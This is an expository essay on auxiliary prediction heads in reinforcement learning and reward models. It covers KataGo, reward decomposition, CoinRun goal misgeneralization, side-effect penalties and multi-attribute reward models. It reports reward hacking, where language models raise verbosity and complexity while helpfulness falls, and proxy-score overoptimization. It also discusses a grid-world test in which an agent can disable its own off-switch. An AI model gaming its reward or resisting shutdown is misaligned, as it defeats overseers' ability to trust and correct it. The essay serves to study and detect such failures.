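But the ownership map doesn't fully explain the win probability. Suppose Black is 10.5 points ahead apart from 20 positions, each equally likely to go to either side. If these positions form one group of stones that will live or die together, Black ends up either 30.5 points ahead or 9.5 behind, so the chance of winning is 50%. If each position is decided independently, Black wins about 99.4% of the time. The ownership map is identical in both cases, but the predicted distribution of scores would differ.

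It is also worth asking which heads affect KataGo's moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the extra heads, such as those for ownership and the opponent's next move, as serving only to speed up training. But this isn't true of the score head. Wu explains that when KataGo searches for a move, it maximises the expected value of a win term plus

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

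where x is the final score difference, x₀ is the score it predicted at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much the score matters (here π is the number 3.14…). KataGo uses the score head's predictions to calculate this term, so changing them could change its moves. Changing the ownership head after training would change only the map. Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing human games, but did not test whether the map helps people understand its choices.

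### Splitting the reward

An extra head explains a decision more directly if the agent uses its output to decide. This is the idea behind reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. The designer splits the reward into meaningful parts, such as fuel costs and a penalty for crashing, and a separate value head learns to predict each part. The agent chooses the action with the highest total

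Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where Q_c is the predicted future reward of type c. The difference between two actions then splits into

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive Δ_c is a reason for preferring a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. If there are many types of reward, a shorter explanation lists only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For example, suppose firing a spacecraft's engine has advantages of 6 for speed, 4 for position and 1 for angle, and disadvantages of 5 for fuel and 2 for stability. The disadvantages add up to 7, and speed and position add up to 10, so those two advantages are enough to explain the choice.

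*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that an earlier method, HRA, split rewards in order to learn faster. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that its heads could give misleading forecasts. In HRA, each head learns from

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Each head therefore assumes that future actions will serve its own type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead train every head on the action with the highest total, which is the one the agent would actually take. For small problems where a table can hold all the values, they prove that this gives the correct value for each type of reward.

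The comparison used a small grid containing gold, treasure, monsters and cliffs. The HRA agent reached the cell below the treasure, then kept pushing against a wall instead of moving up to collect it. Collecting the treasure would end the game, and the gold head predicted that any other move would leave time to fetch gold as well. The agent never went to fetch the gold, so the heads' predictions were wrong about what would happen next, but they correctly explained the agent's choice because it acted on their total.

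In a second test, agents learned to land a simulated spacecraft. To make learning easier, the simulator's designers had added shaping rewards, which are small rewards for things like slowing down and approaching the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that these rewards determined almost all the agents' choices, even near the ground, where they had expected the crash penalty to matter most. This could be a problem if slowing down and landing safely ever required different actions. But there may be a harmless explanation. Each comparison changes only one action, and if the agent can correct a poor action a moment later, that action barely affects the risk of a crash.

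The heads also exposed a training fault when some of HRA's heads predicted large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters, which had produced small errors that later grew. The fault would probably have gone unnoticed with a single value head, because a positive total can be reasonable.

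Reward decomposition can therefore explain a preference in terms of predicted rewards, but it can't explain why a head predicts a particular reward. It also covers only the types of reward that the designer defined. Juozapaitis and colleagues relied on their own case studies, though they mention a separate study with non-experts. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to agents that learn a separate policy, and uses the heads to find out why training fails.

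Other methods predict events instead of rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain actions by the states an agent expects to reach, and 10 that use expected rewards. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) predict what will happen at each future time step after a given action, including actions the agent did not choose. They present the method as a way to understand an agent's plans and adjust its reward function. It could also help identify an agent's goal, if different goals would lead to different outcomes in the situations examined.

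### Coins and walls

The game CoinRun shows why this condition matters. The agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

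If the agent also had a head that predicted reward, like UNREAL's, that head would be as ambiguous as the agent. In the training levels, every reward comes when the agent touches a coin beside the end wall, so the head could predict these rewards equally well by recognising either the coin or the wall.

Replacing the reward head with one that predicts contact with the coin wouldn't help by itself. In the training levels, contact and reward always occur together, so both heads would have the same labels and could learn the same rule, which might not depend on the coin.

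The agents' value heads had this problem. Langosco and colleagues compared a value head's output on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Another experiment showed that reaching the wall was not the agent's goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value head still gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent went through it and continued to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the value head had learned to assign a high value to being beside the wall. Heads trained together on the same reward can therefore learn different rules, so using one to predict what the other will do can be misleading.

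Levels with the coin elsewhere can distinguish the goals. This doesn't require a new head, because it is enough to record whether the agent touches the coin. But the result needs a baseline, because an agent that only heads right will often find the coin in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 such levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one example, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

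A contact head could still help predict the failure. A researcher could freeze the agent, let it play levels with moved coins, and train a head to predict whether it will touch the coin. This prediction is a general value function with the agent's own policy as π and a signal of 1 for contact. For an agent that runs to the right, the prediction should be low whenever the coin is off its path. If the agent's internal state doesn't record where the coin is, the head may do little better than predict the average rate of contact, and a separate network that takes the screen as input would work better.

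Training on levels that separate the goals can also produce a better agent. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level. This approach worked less well in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

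In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, but got a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Recording the number of keys collected as well as the reward makes this habit much easier to see.

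### Several goals from the same data

Researchers may not know in advance which goals to compare. Armstrong and colleagues propose having an algorithm produce several reward functions that fit the same training data, then asking a person to choose between them. Their method, ACE, first learned which situations in the ordinary CoinRun levels led to a reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward information, and used the new images to produce two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand side of the level.

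A person could then look at an image that scored highly under each candidate function and pick the right function. The researchers trained the agent further on levels where the coins had been moved, using the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
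| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The agent with the chosen reward function also turned back for the coin where the ordinary agent stayed at the wall. This is good evidence that its goal had changed, though the agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels.

ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain in detail how it finds the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues also describe DivDis, a related method for classifiers that is easier to follow. DivDis gives one network several heads that all predict the main target. Each head must fit the labelled data, but a penalty discourages the heads' predictions from carrying the same information on unlabelled data. In CoinRun, one head might then learn to recognise the coin and another the wall.

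Both methods need new situations where the candidate goals no longer coincide. They don't need labels for those situations, but a person must recognise which candidate is correct. This is easy when the candidates are a coin and a wall, but it would be harder if they had no simple description, or if neither was what the designer wanted.

### Detecting side effects

An agent can also pursue the intended goal but cause damage along the way. A designer who rewards a robot for reaching a door might not think to penalise breaking a vase. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which uses auxiliary reward functions to discourage such damage without listing every kind. The agent learns how well it could do on each auxiliary reward if it pursued it, and receives a penalty for actions that change this ability:

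R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward, Q_i is the value function for the i-th auxiliary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase, for example, changes how well the agent could achieve any goal that involves the vase. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, partly to discourage the agent from blocking attempts to switch it off.

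Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, with side effects such as getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. The auxiliary rewards were random and contained no information about crates, yet as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The researchers' explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one option often affects many others.

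The basic version failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because Q_i includes the reward from disabling the switch at the next step instead. The difference is only 1, so there is almost no penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps of doing nothing, which would show that the agent gets switched off if it doesn't act.

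*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. Agents get rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones, but no penalty for destroying green cells, which they often do. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing.

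The penalty was averaged over the auxiliary rewards, without the scaling in the earlier formula, and the experiment used only one such reward. The agent collected images during 100,000 steps of random exploration, and a network learned to compress each image into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning the value function for this reward, then trained on its task with the penalty.

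| Task | Reward compared with ordinary training | Side effects compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects on all four tasks, though by widely varying amounts. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting state reduced side effects more on two of the tasks, but it lowered the reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, agents with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, so these results do not show how well the agents would avoid side effects on new levels.

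The auxiliary value function works as a rough detector of side effects. A large change in it indicates that an action has affected what the agent could do, but does not indicate what the action affected or whether anyone would mind. Turner and colleagues had to measure the green cells separately to tell that the penalty protected them. They could not explain why using four or eight auxiliary rewards did not bring the improvement they had seen in the small grid worlds, and they call for work on interpreting the auxiliary value functions.

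*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out other limitations. The agent has to learn a value function for every auxiliary reward, there is no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees that harmful actions will be rare. In SafeLife, for example, raising λ too far made the agent stop moving. Its method allows other scores in place of the auxiliary value functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone presumably still has to identify which outcomes are undesirable, the task that random auxiliary rewards were originally meant to avoid.

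## Reward models that score several attributes

In CoinRun, a program can determine the reward by checking whether the agent has touched the coin. For most questions people ask a chatbot, no such simple rule identifies a good answer, so developers often learn the reward from human judgements. They train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the answers don't improve in the way the developers intended.

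### One score from pairs of answers

A scalar reward model gives each answer a single number. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is σ(1), or 73%. Training minimises cross-entropy, which in this example is 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if they chose b. The prediction and the cross-entropy depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one question would change neither.

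The label records which answer won but not why. If the better answers in the training pairs also tend to be longer, the loss is lowest when the model gives credit for both quality and length, just as a model trained on the two-hospital data combines the lesion with the hospital. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that predictors using only the surface form of two answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. This doesn't prove that people judged by appearance, since good answers may also look better, but a reward model could match many of their choices without checking any facts.

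Suppose a reward model has in effect learned to add up correctness and presentation, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

| | Correctness | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer B | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A is σ(0), or 50%, the same as for two identical answers. Separate scores would show that the answers have opposite strengths. A language model trained on the total also gets the same reward for a point of presentation as for a point of correctness, and presentation may be easier to improve.

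Something similar happens when researchers average a reward model's results over different kinds of test. RM-Bench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. In some pairs the better answer is detailed and the worse one is brief, in others it is the reverse, and in the rest both have the same style. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, list results for nine models, including these two:

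| Reward model | Better answer is detailed | Same style | Better answer is brief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B, one score | 89.9% | 74.0% | 44.0% | 69.3% |
| Nemotron-340B, several attributes | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |

The two models' average scores are almost equal, but the first model does worse than guessing when the better answer is brief, so its score must depend partly on detail. The second model is about a hundred times larger, so the difference may not come from its attribute scores.

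### Ratings for separate attributes

*HelpSteer* (2023), the first in a series of datasets from NVIDIA, contained about 37,000 answers rated on several attributes. For its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The final *HelpSteer2* dataset has 21,362 answers, two for each prompt.

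The researchers' reward model has one linear head per attribute. If h is the network's internal state after it has processed the answer, head k outputs w_k · h, where w_k is the head's weight vector. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the human rating for attribute k. They argue that a model with a separate verbosity head is less likely to confuse length with quality.

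| Attribute | Agreement between raters, at first | Agreement, final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

An agreement of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers clarified the instructions during the project, but some of the increase comes from selection, because they kept the three ratings that agreed most and excluded about half of all annotations. Even so, raters agreed only moderately on coherence and complexity, so a head trained on either has a less reliable target than one trained on helpfulness.

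The extra heads did not make the model better at choosing between answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench, another test made of pairs of answers, while a model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. The difference is small, but the paper also points out that a single score avoids conflicts between attributes and the need to choose weights for them.

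The same paper shows that ratings lose information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The annotators also explained their preferences in writing, but these explanations did not help training. A model trained to write an explanation before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and a similar model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0.

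The series has since moved towards overall preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators compared 40,476 pairs of answers and explained each choice in one or two sentences. *RLBFF* (2025) turns written feedback from the HelpSteer3 project into principles that an answer either satisfies or does not. Because people wrote that feedback about particular answers, the principles can vary from one question to the next, unlike the five fixed attributes.

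### Removing length and learning weights

ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and others, gives a reward model one head for quality and one for length, both reading from a shared representation. The length head captures the part of people's preferences that length can explain. This auxiliary target reduces the influence of length on the quality score, so developers can use the quality head alone.

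ArmoRM, by Haoxiang Wang and others, keeps its attribute heads. A second network, called a gating network, assigns a weight to each attribute, and the total is

r(x, y) = Σ_k g_k(x) · r_k(x, y)

where x is the question, y the answer, r_k the score for attribute k and g_k its weight. The difference between two answers to the same question then splits into one term per attribute, as in reward decomposition. The drawback is the amount of data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attribute heads learned from about 585,000 samples and the gating network from about a million.

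### Training on pairs and attributes together

Large collections of preferences are easier to obtain than careful attribute ratings. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained one network on both. A single-score head w_S and several attribute heads W_M read from the same internal state f(x, y), and training minimises

−E[log σ(w_S · (f(x, y_c) − f(x, y_r)))] + E‖W_Mᵀ f(x, y) − a‖²

The first term covers pairs with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, and the second covers answers with attribute ratings a. The two terms can use different questions and answers. After training, developers can use the single score, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two.

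Each kind of head did better with joint training. These are RewardBench scores for networks trained on 40,000 preference pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings, or both:

| Base model and head | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, single score | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B, mean of attributes | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, single score | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mean of attributes | 66.0 | 79.9 |

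The joint networks learned from more data than either alternative, which could explain some of the gain. But in a smaller experiment, the researchers derived the pairs from the same dataset as the attribute ratings, and the single-score head still improved from 52.9 to 56.4. An 8B version with a gating network matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 using only 20,000 samples with attribute ratings.

They then tested whether the scores remained reliable under optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The researchers increased n from 1 to 405 and measured the quality of the chosen answers with a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning, without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. In the harder version of both tests, the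 questions came from a different source than the reward model's training data.

With a small base model in this harder version, the gold score rose steadily under the joint model's single-score head, both in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. With ODIN, it rose modestly in best-of-n sampling but fell in reinforcement learning, so removing only the influence of length was not enough. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked well in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the ordinary single-score model because the separate attribute model was too weak. With a larger base model, the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking in the harder version.

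Finally, the researchers trained a language model on the joint network's single score. They had GPT-4o compare its answers to 500 questions with those of language models trained with an ordinary reward model or with GRM, a reward model that is also trained to generate text.

| Reward model training data | Compared with | Joint model wins | Joint model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | Ordinary model | 75.7% | 23.8% |
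| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | GRM | 69.5% | 30.1% |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | Ordinary model | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | GRM | 65.7% | 33.6% |

These margins are too large to be due to chance. However, GPT-4o was instructed to consider the answers' level of detail, so the comparison itself may favour longer answers.

### A lower bound on the attribute scores

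Why should a single-score head benefit from attribute ratings it doesn't use? Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem. If r_s is the single score and r_m is the mean of the attribute scores, then for every answer

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

where c and ε are constants. A high single score therefore guarantees a certain average quality across the attributes.

The proof treats the internal state as fixed and finds the best weights for each head. It then splits every attribute score into two parts:

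r_k = β_k · r_s + e_k

The first part varies with the single score, and β_k is positive if attribute k tends to rise with that score. The remainder e_k comes from directions in the internal state that are unrelated to the single score in the preference data. When we average the attributes, c is the mean of the β_k, and ε limits how much the remainders can lower that average.

The theorem assumes that the β_k sum to zero or more, meaning that the attributes, taken together, do not correlate negatively with the single score. The researchers consider this reasonable because people usually choose answers with better attributes. If the sum is zero, c is also zero and the bound gives no information about the effect of a high single score.

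The bound also applies only to the mean attribute score. Suppose c is 0.5, ε is 0.2 and an answer has a single score of 2, with all scores measured relative to an average answer. The mean attribute score must then be at least 0.8. An answer that scores 2 for complexity, 2 for verbosity and 0 for the other three attributes has a mean of exactly 0.8, so it satisfies the bound even though it is only longer and more complicated than average.

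The theorem doesn't explain the benefit of joint training either, because its proof works for any two sets of heads fitted to the same fixed internal state, whether or not the attribute ratings helped to shape that state. A second theorem addresses the benefit, on the grounds that correlated targets provide more information about the shared parameters. This is essentially Caruana's explanation for why laboratory results helped to predict deaths from pneumonia.

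### Agreement leaves less to discover

Smaller remainders e_k tighten the bound but make the attribute scores less useful for detecting an answer that scores well for the wrong reason. If the remainders were all zero, every attribute score would be a fixed multiple of the single score, and the attribute heads would add no information.

Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 rarely differ by much. Their correlation is 0.943 and their standard deviations are about 1.27, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.43 points on the five-point scale. Verbosity is a more useful warning sign because it is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness. If training raises a model's reward and verbosity but not its helpfulness, something has probably gone wrong.

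Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on an ordinary single score and measured its answers with the joint network's attribute heads. Complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. The auxiliary targets therefore showed how the model raised its main score. The result also shows that attributes that are correlated in ordinary answers may not stay correlated in answers optimised for a high score.

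Training the language model on the joint network's own single score instead raised all five attribute scores. This is weaker evidence, because the reward and the attribute scores came from the same internal state, and an error in that state could raise both. The gold score, which is a more independent check, also rose.

The attribute heads may not measure what their names suggest. In RM-Bench pairs, the jointly trained complexity head scored detailed answers higher than brief ones, by an average of 0.26 when the detailed answer was better and 0.30 when the brief answer was better. The verbosity head scored brief answers higher, by 0.30 and 0.33 respectively. The paper may have reversed the verbosity scale. If not, anyone who relied on this head to detect excessive length would be misled.

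### Different flaws behind the same score

Most reward models output only one score, but their internal states contain much more information. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scalar reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and one containing one of 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 pairs on legal and professional questions, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini inserted the flaws, and law students checked the results. The flawed versions were on average only 1% longer, so length can't explain most failures to score the good answer higher. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test.

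The table shows how often four of the models gave the good answer the higher score:

| Reward model | All 13 kinds | Invented legal sources | Missing part of a legal test | Reasoning slanted towards the user | Caveats removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B | 68% | 34% | 59% | 94% | 71% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70% | 94% | 46% | 51% | 74% |
| FsfairX, 8B | 72% | 84% | 57% | 90% | 40% |
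| GRM, 3B | 74% | 44% | 67% | 74% | 21% |

The models' overall results are within 7 points of each other, but their weaknesses are very different. One almost always scores answers with invented sources lower, while another usually scores them higher. As with the pneumothorax classifiers, the overall figure does not show which kinds of cases a model gets wrong.

The researchers then looked for these flaws in the models' internal states. A scalar head computes r = w · h. For each model, they chose the three or four legal or professional flaws it handled worst and took the training pairs where it gave the flawed answer the higher score. For each kind of flaw k, they averaged the difference in internal state between flawed and good answers:

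v_k = mean of (h_flawed − h_good), scaled to length 1

The directions v_k for a given model span a subspace. If P projects onto it, the edited head is

w_new = w − αPw

With α = 1, moving the internal state within this subspace no longer changes the score. The researchers chose an α between 1.1 and 2.5 for each model, which makes the score penalise the flaws. The rest of the network stays the same.

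After the edit, accuracy on new pairs with the chosen flaws rose for all eight models, by 15 to 36 percentage points. Ordinary retraining on the same examples, mixed with general preference data, produced smaller gains. On the other flaws, accuracy rose for five models and fell by up to 2 points for three. The change in scores after the edit is evidence that the heads used these directions, which a probe alone could not show.

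Liu and colleagues also estimated a "style" direction by comparing the internal states of long and short answers. The flaw directions overlapped with it (average cosine similarity 0.40), but removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on the chosen flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the parts of the flaw directions unrelated to style raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the full flaw directions raised it by 16.7. A head that absorbs length, like ODIN's, would therefore probably miss much of the problem.

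The paper concludes that style and the other components interact, but a simpler explanation is that their effects on the score add up. Suppose a flawed answer leads by 0.9 points, and removing either style or the other components cuts the lead by 0.5. Removing one leaves the flawed answer ahead by 0.4, while removing both puts the good answer ahead by 0.1. The number of correct choices can therefore jump without any interaction in the score.

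The number of dimensions also depends partly on the method. The researchers estimated one direction for each of the four flaws they chose, so the subspace could have at most four dimensions. Some directions came from only three pairs. They did show that a reward model's internal state can represent different flaws differently while its head turns all of them into a higher score. Someone who looks only at the score can't tell an invented source from a missing caveat. Separate heads might distinguish them, but training those heads would require labelled examples of each flaw. The researchers have not tested whether the edited models prevent reward hacking when used to train a language model.

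### When attribute scores explain a total

Attribute scores can explain a total only if the total is calculated from them. ArmoRM calculates its total this way, so changing an attribute score changes the total unless that score's weight is zero. In the joint network, the single-score head computes its output directly from the internal state, so deleting the attribute heads after training would not change that output. The attribute scores there are additional measurements of the answer, much as KataGo's ownership map is an additional forecast of the game.

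Even when the total does depend on the attribute scores, those scores may not be separate judgements. Psychologists have known since the 1920s that a rater's overall impression influences ratings of particular qualities, which they call the halo effect. A simple model is

rating of attribute k = (1 − λ) · true value + λ · overall impression

Suppose an answer deserves 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, and the rater's overall impression is 2. With λ = 0.5, the rater gives 1.5 and 3, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.5. The halo effect therefore makes the disagreements an investigator is looking for harder to see.

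HelpSteer2's raters scored all five attributes of an answer, so their overall impression of the answer could have influenced each score. *HelpSteer2* attributes the rising correlation between correctness and helpfulness to better language models, whose answers are nearly all coherent, so factual accuracy matters more for overall helpfulness.

A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. If two individual raters agree at 0.79, the average of three has a reliability of about

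3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If raters' errors on correctness were unrelated to their errors on helpfulness, the correlation between the two averages could be at most 0.92. The actual correlation is 0.943, so the errors are probably related. Related errors need not come from a halo effect, since a rater who wrongly believes an answer is false has good reason to lower both ratings.

Language models, which now provide many attribute ratings, also show the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian and 1,400 American student essays. He measured the halo effect as the correlation left between a model's sub-scores after accounting for essay quality and grader severity. Requesting each sub-score separately halved the effect. His planned comparison suggested that the effect was at least as large in the models as in trained human graders, but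 a comparison using the same grading scheme for both found no credible difference. The study tested essays rather than chatbot answers, but separate requests are easy to use for both. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements for each criterion as its main method to limit the halo effect.

People can also separate attributes from their overall preference. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges agreed that one answer was more cautious and the other more direct. Two preferred the cautious answer overall and five preferred the direct one. If overall preference had determined the attribute ratings, the judges would have disagreed on those too.

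### Attributes missing from the list

A reward model's heads measure only the attributes its designers chose to include. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) tested how well answers suited particular users. The researchers used an existing reward model to estimate the five HelpSteer2 attributes and found that these scores had little correlation with which answer was better personalised. An answer could therefore score well on all five and still suit the user poorly.

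Some flaws in the legal test would be hard to detect for the same reason. Removing caveats such as "in most cases" might make an answer seem clearer and more direct, and none of the five attributes measures whether its confidence is justified. A correctness head could penalise the answer, but only if the raters had noticed the missing caveats.

Longer lists reduce this problem but make the results harder to interpret. *JudgeProfile* compared the cautious and direct answers on 87 attributes. The language models acting as judges found 43 attributes to be stronger in one answer and 39 to be stronger in the other. An investigator still has to find out which of these 82 differences affected the overall verdict. The flexible principles in *RLBFF* are more selective because they come from features that annotators chose to mention, but this leaves out any flaw the annotators didn't notice.

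### Weights that hide a trade-off

Once a developer adds attribute scores together, the total can again conceal what the separate scores revealed. To train language models, *HelpSteer2* combined three of its five attributes into a "goodness" score:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench. An answer rated 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence gets 6.05. An answer rated 4, 3 and 3 gets 6.35, so it ranks higher despite being less correct. That ranking may be reasonable for a poem but bad for a question about medication.

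Reinforcement learning on this score raised a language model's result on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness, from 7.96 to 8.13. But its result on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can pick out true answers, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight in the score. The researchers suspect the drop occurred because the training data contained too few multiple-choice questions.

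A gating network can give correctness more weight for medical questions than for poems, but it still learns its weights from overall preferences. If the people who gave those preferences were swayed by confident language, the network can learn to give more weight to attributes that correlate with it. Among the seven judges in the *JudgeProfile* example, those who agreed on both attributes still disagreed about which answer was better, so there may be no single correct set of weights. Some developers avoid a fixed sum by training the language model on several rewards directly.

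## Optimised targets and targets kept aside for checking

Training a language model on several rewards leaves its developers with fewer ways to check the result. An optimised target is any target, main or auxiliary, that the model is trained to improve. A held-out target is an auxiliary target that developers measure but never train on. It can help developers tell real improvement from reward hacking, because training has put no direct pressure on it. For example, Zhang and colleagues' attribute scores could reveal longer and less helpful answers because the language model was trained on a different score.

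### Proxy scores and gold scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a held-out target to measure reward hacking. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a "gold" reward model stood in for people. This one had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

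The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers describe the gold score R with one formula for each method:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. R is zero at the start, α sets the initial benefit of optimisation, and β sets how quickly the benefit fades. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

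For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2.5 here. Picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a slightly lower gold score than picking the best of 100, although the proxy score is much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

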